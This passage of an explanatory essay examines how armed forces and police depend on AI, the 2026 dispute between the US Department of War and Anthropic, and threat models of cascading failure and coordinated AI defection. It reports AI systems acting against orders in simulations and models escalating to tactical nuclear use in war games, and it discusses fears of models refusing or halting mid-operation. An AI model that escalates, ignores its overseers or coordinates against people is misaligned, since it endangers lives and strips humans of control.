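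Police forces have automated watching and searching far more than coercion. Thousands of US agencies use automatic number-plate readers, many of them from one company, Flock Safety. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, but an officer controlled the robot remotely. Even the Chinese patrol robots that Tokson describes mostly find people for officers to arrest. If all these systems stopped working at once, police would solve fewer crimes, but officers could still arrest people on a government's orders.

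### How much the forces share

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But when the department opened a common AI platform, GenAI.mil, to about three million military and civilian staff that December, it began with a single model, Google's Gemini. If Gemini gave a wrong answer about a future enemy, planners in every service could receive the same one at the same time.

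Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, so products from two contractors may rely on the same model. They also describe a US plan called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services, using AI to interpret the information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Such a network would help commanders see everything at once, but it would also let one bad input reach more systems. The plan is some way from complete. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Defense Department create a framework to guide the plan's spending and measure its progress.

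Ukraine has already had a common-cause failure. On 24 July 2025 Starlink, the satellite internet service its units depend on for communication and video, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blamed its internal software. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that the service was out along the entire front and that units had flown missions without a video feed. The front held, but an enemy who had known in advance when the outage would happen might have exploited it much more.

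That failure didn't require AI, and most failures that could disable a modern army all at once probably wouldn't either. If every AI model stopped tonight, American staffs would plan more slowly and Ukrainian pilots would lose more drones to jamming, but both armies could keep fighting. Losing satellites, fuel or the drones themselves would hurt them much more.

### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to remove one AI supplier, Anthropic, from its armed forces, which gives a rough idea of how much they depended on it. The Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance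 of Americans.

In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, recounts that Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a company that agreed to any lawful use would have had no grounds for objecting to them.

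Amodei refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion. Amodei allowed in the statement that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that current AI systems are not reliable enough for them and lack the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind, because agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anybody's life.

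The government treated the dispute as a question of who commands. In an April post quoted by Fox News, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, and that the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems.

The penalties went beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Donald Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from any dealings with the company, even those unrelated to the military. These orders appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from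 its systems as soon as practical and within 180 days.

That deadline is a rough official estimate of how replaceable Claude was. The department apparently could not switch overnight, or it would not have needed six months. But it could probably fight without Claude, since it ordered the removal and then defended the order during a war. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation, citing the need to avoid managing how the department secures "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The removal was also much less disruptive than a failure would be, because the department chose the time, other suppliers were available, and Amodei had promised to help with the transition.

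In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the record behind its actions "slim". But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing.

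The majority's reasoning in September is the closest American law has come to discussing AI that ignores orders. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the court also accepted a related fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised. At a hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

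In these judges' version, the force stops because a company built it to stop, not because it has aims of its own, so the dispute is about which humans a machine obeys. By Amodei's account, the two exclusions had not, as far as the company knew, hindered the armed forces' use of its models. The department was guarding against a possible future refusal. But a supplier's limits can obstruct unlawful orders as well as lawful ones. If every supplier gives up such limits, commanders get a more predictable force, and the check that refusal provides depends more on the soldiers who remain.

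### Why the human share may keep shrinking

People still make most of the decisions, but Fujimoto and Benz argue in their June 2026 paper that this will be hard to sustain. As AI systems take over more of an army's work, its operations become faster and harder to follow, until human supervisors can no longer supervise them. In the extreme case, a country might come to rank its military AI systems above the welfare of its people. In one of their examples, which involves no weapons, an AI system monitors hospital reports, wastewater and environmental sensors for signs of an outbreak. Officials come to depend on it alone, although reliable warning may need many different experts.

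Their remedy is for each country to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their armed forces. A country doesn't have to trust those humans to want this. It only has to think that hostile officers are less dangerous than machines that pursue military objectives without compassion. An agreement to keep humans in control could reduce the pressure to automate, because neither side would be slowing down alone.

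Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors under a 1987 nuclear treaty had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI, and a country could remove a human approval step with a software update after the inspectors left. They propose research into whether computing power reliably indicates how dangerous a military system is, since inspectors might be able to monitor computing power. If it doesn't, countries may have to rely on one another's promises.

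The paper is an argument about incentives and does not measure how much control commanders have already given up. The dispute over Claude fits the paper's forecast in one respect, since the US government fought hard to keep a supplier from ruling out fully autonomous weapons. But wanting that option does not mean the government has such weapons, and so far the military says that in practice a person still makes the final decision.

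### Which premises of the endings hold

| What the endings assume | Where it matters | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most of the fighting and policing | The ignored order, Shulman's robot army | No. People still make arrests and choose most targets |
| Leaders have no other force to call on | The ignored order | No. They have human soldiers and police |
| Many systems share a supplier, model or network | The cascade | Partly. Advice and communications share more than weapons do |
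| Models from different companies fail alike | The cascade | Yes for exam answers, with early signs for harmful behaviour. Untested for weapons |
| AI systems sometimes act against orders | The ignored order | Yes, in simulations |
| AI systems turn on people together | Coordinated defection | These experiments did not test it |
| Rivalry makes it costly to hold back | Christiano's 2021 story, Shulman's arms race | Largely, to judge by US policy |

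The practice of armed forces suggests that having several suppliers is reasonable protection, since the Pentagon could plan to drop one of them within six months. But the experiments suggest that the remaining suppliers' models may well have many of the same weaknesses. The experiments should count for more here, because being able to replace one supplier over several months is little evidence of whether its competitors would fail on the same day. At present, these armies' main protection against a joint failure is that they still have people and equipment that work without any of the models.

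The department and the judges who sided with it worried that models were too restrained and might stop in the middle of an operation. In the simulated crises, however, models escalated and would not back down. Payne's paper is dated nine days before Amodei's refusal, and in its games Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic, which the government was about to blacklist for its restrictions, used tactical nuclear weapons more often than either rival. A contract can forbid a use even if the model behind it escalates when given command in a game. Removing a supplier's restrictions would therefore do nothing to fix the escalation found in the experiments, and might bring the models closer to decisions where it would matter.
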